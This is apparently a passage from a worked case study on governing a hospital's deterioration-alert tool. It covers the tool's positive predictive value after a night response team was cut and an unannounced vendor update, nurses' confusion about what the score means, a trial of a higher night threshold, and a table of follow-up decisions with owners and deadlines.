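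*Are the outputs still useful?* The PPV is steady at 20% on both shifts, so a review of accuracy alone would have passed the tool. The night figure is a little odd, because if the night team had been preventing emergencies, more flagged patients should have deteriorated once the team was gone, raising the measured PPV. The team may have prevented fewer emergencies than everyone believed, or the model may have become slightly worse at the same time. There are too few cases to tell, so the data scientist makes a note to check again in January.

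*Has anything changed that nobody accounted for?* The IT manager finds a vendor's notice in a shared mailbox about an update with "improved handling of missing values". It went live on 15 September, and the tool owner never heard about it. Only 16 of the quarter's 92 days came after the update, so the reassuring quarterly figure mostly describes software that the hospital no longer uses. In those 16 days, 30 of 160 alerts were correct, or 19%, but with so few alerts the true PPV could be anywhere from 13% to 26%.

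*Does user confusion point to a gap?* Night staff sent 33 questions per 1,000 alerts, nine times the day rate, mostly about what the score meant. Of the ten night nurses the owner had interviewed, four thought a score of 65 meant a 65% chance of deterioration, and seven weren't sure whom to call. The screen still shows "Response team notified" at night, which is no longer true. Some nurses had probably misunderstood the score since go-live, but this hardly mattered while a team that understood it arrived within half an hour.

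Keeping the alert during the day is an easy decision. Retiring it altogether would lose a tool that works for most of its alerts. At night, retraining alone would teach nurses what 65 means, but they would still have no one to call. Pausing the alert at night would lose about 30 correct alerts a quarter that staff still respond to promptly.

The data scientist has tried a higher night threshold on the quarter's saved scores. A threshold of 75 would have produced 184 night alerts, 55 of them correct, for a PPV of 30%. That is two alerts a night instead of four, and the clinical lead thinks the doctor on call could manage two. If the doctor responded promptly to 85% of them, about 47 correct alerts a quarter would get a prompt response. The figure is 30 under the present arrangement and would have been 63 with the old response team. However, 19 correct alerts a quarter would no longer appear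 at the higher threshold.

The group concludes that restoring the team would be best and that the higher threshold is an acceptable stopgap. But nearly all the saved scores come from the old version, so somebody has to rerun the data on the new version before the threshold changes. The administrator agrees to pay for temporary night cover until then.

| Decision | Owner | Deadline | Follow-up check |
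|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the alert by day | Tool owner | January review | PPV and response times |
| Provide temporary night cover | Administrator | 9 October | Daily list of unanswered alerts |
| Compare the two versions on saved data | Data scientist | 16 October | Chart review of patients flagged by only one |
| Adjust: raise the night threshold to 75, if the comparison supports it, and alert the doctor on call | Clinical lead | 23 October | Response times for four weeks; emergencies among patients scoring 65 to 74 |
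| Correct the night screen, then retrain night staff | Night nurse manager | 30 October | Interviews with ten different nurses |
| Decide whether to restore the team | Medical director | 30 November | Report to the hospital board |

Four weeks at two alerts a night would produce 56 alerts. If the doctor responds promptly to 48 of them, or 86%, the true rate is probably between 74% and 93%, which would be a clear improvement on 40%. The group also agrees in advance that a rate below 70% would count as failure. The medical director must then either bring the team back at once or pause the alert at night, after checking that nurses are recording paper scores. The follow-up for the retraining is another round of interviews, because an attendance sheet would show only that people attended.

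The problem took three months to come to light because nobody had connected the cut, which the administrator's department approved in May, with the go-live record, which listed the response team as a workflow assumption. The loss of the team should have triggered an early review on 1 July. The owner adds staffing cuts to the change log, links each cut to every tool that depends on the posts, and asks the vendor to send future notices to a named person and a deputy instead of a shared mailbox.
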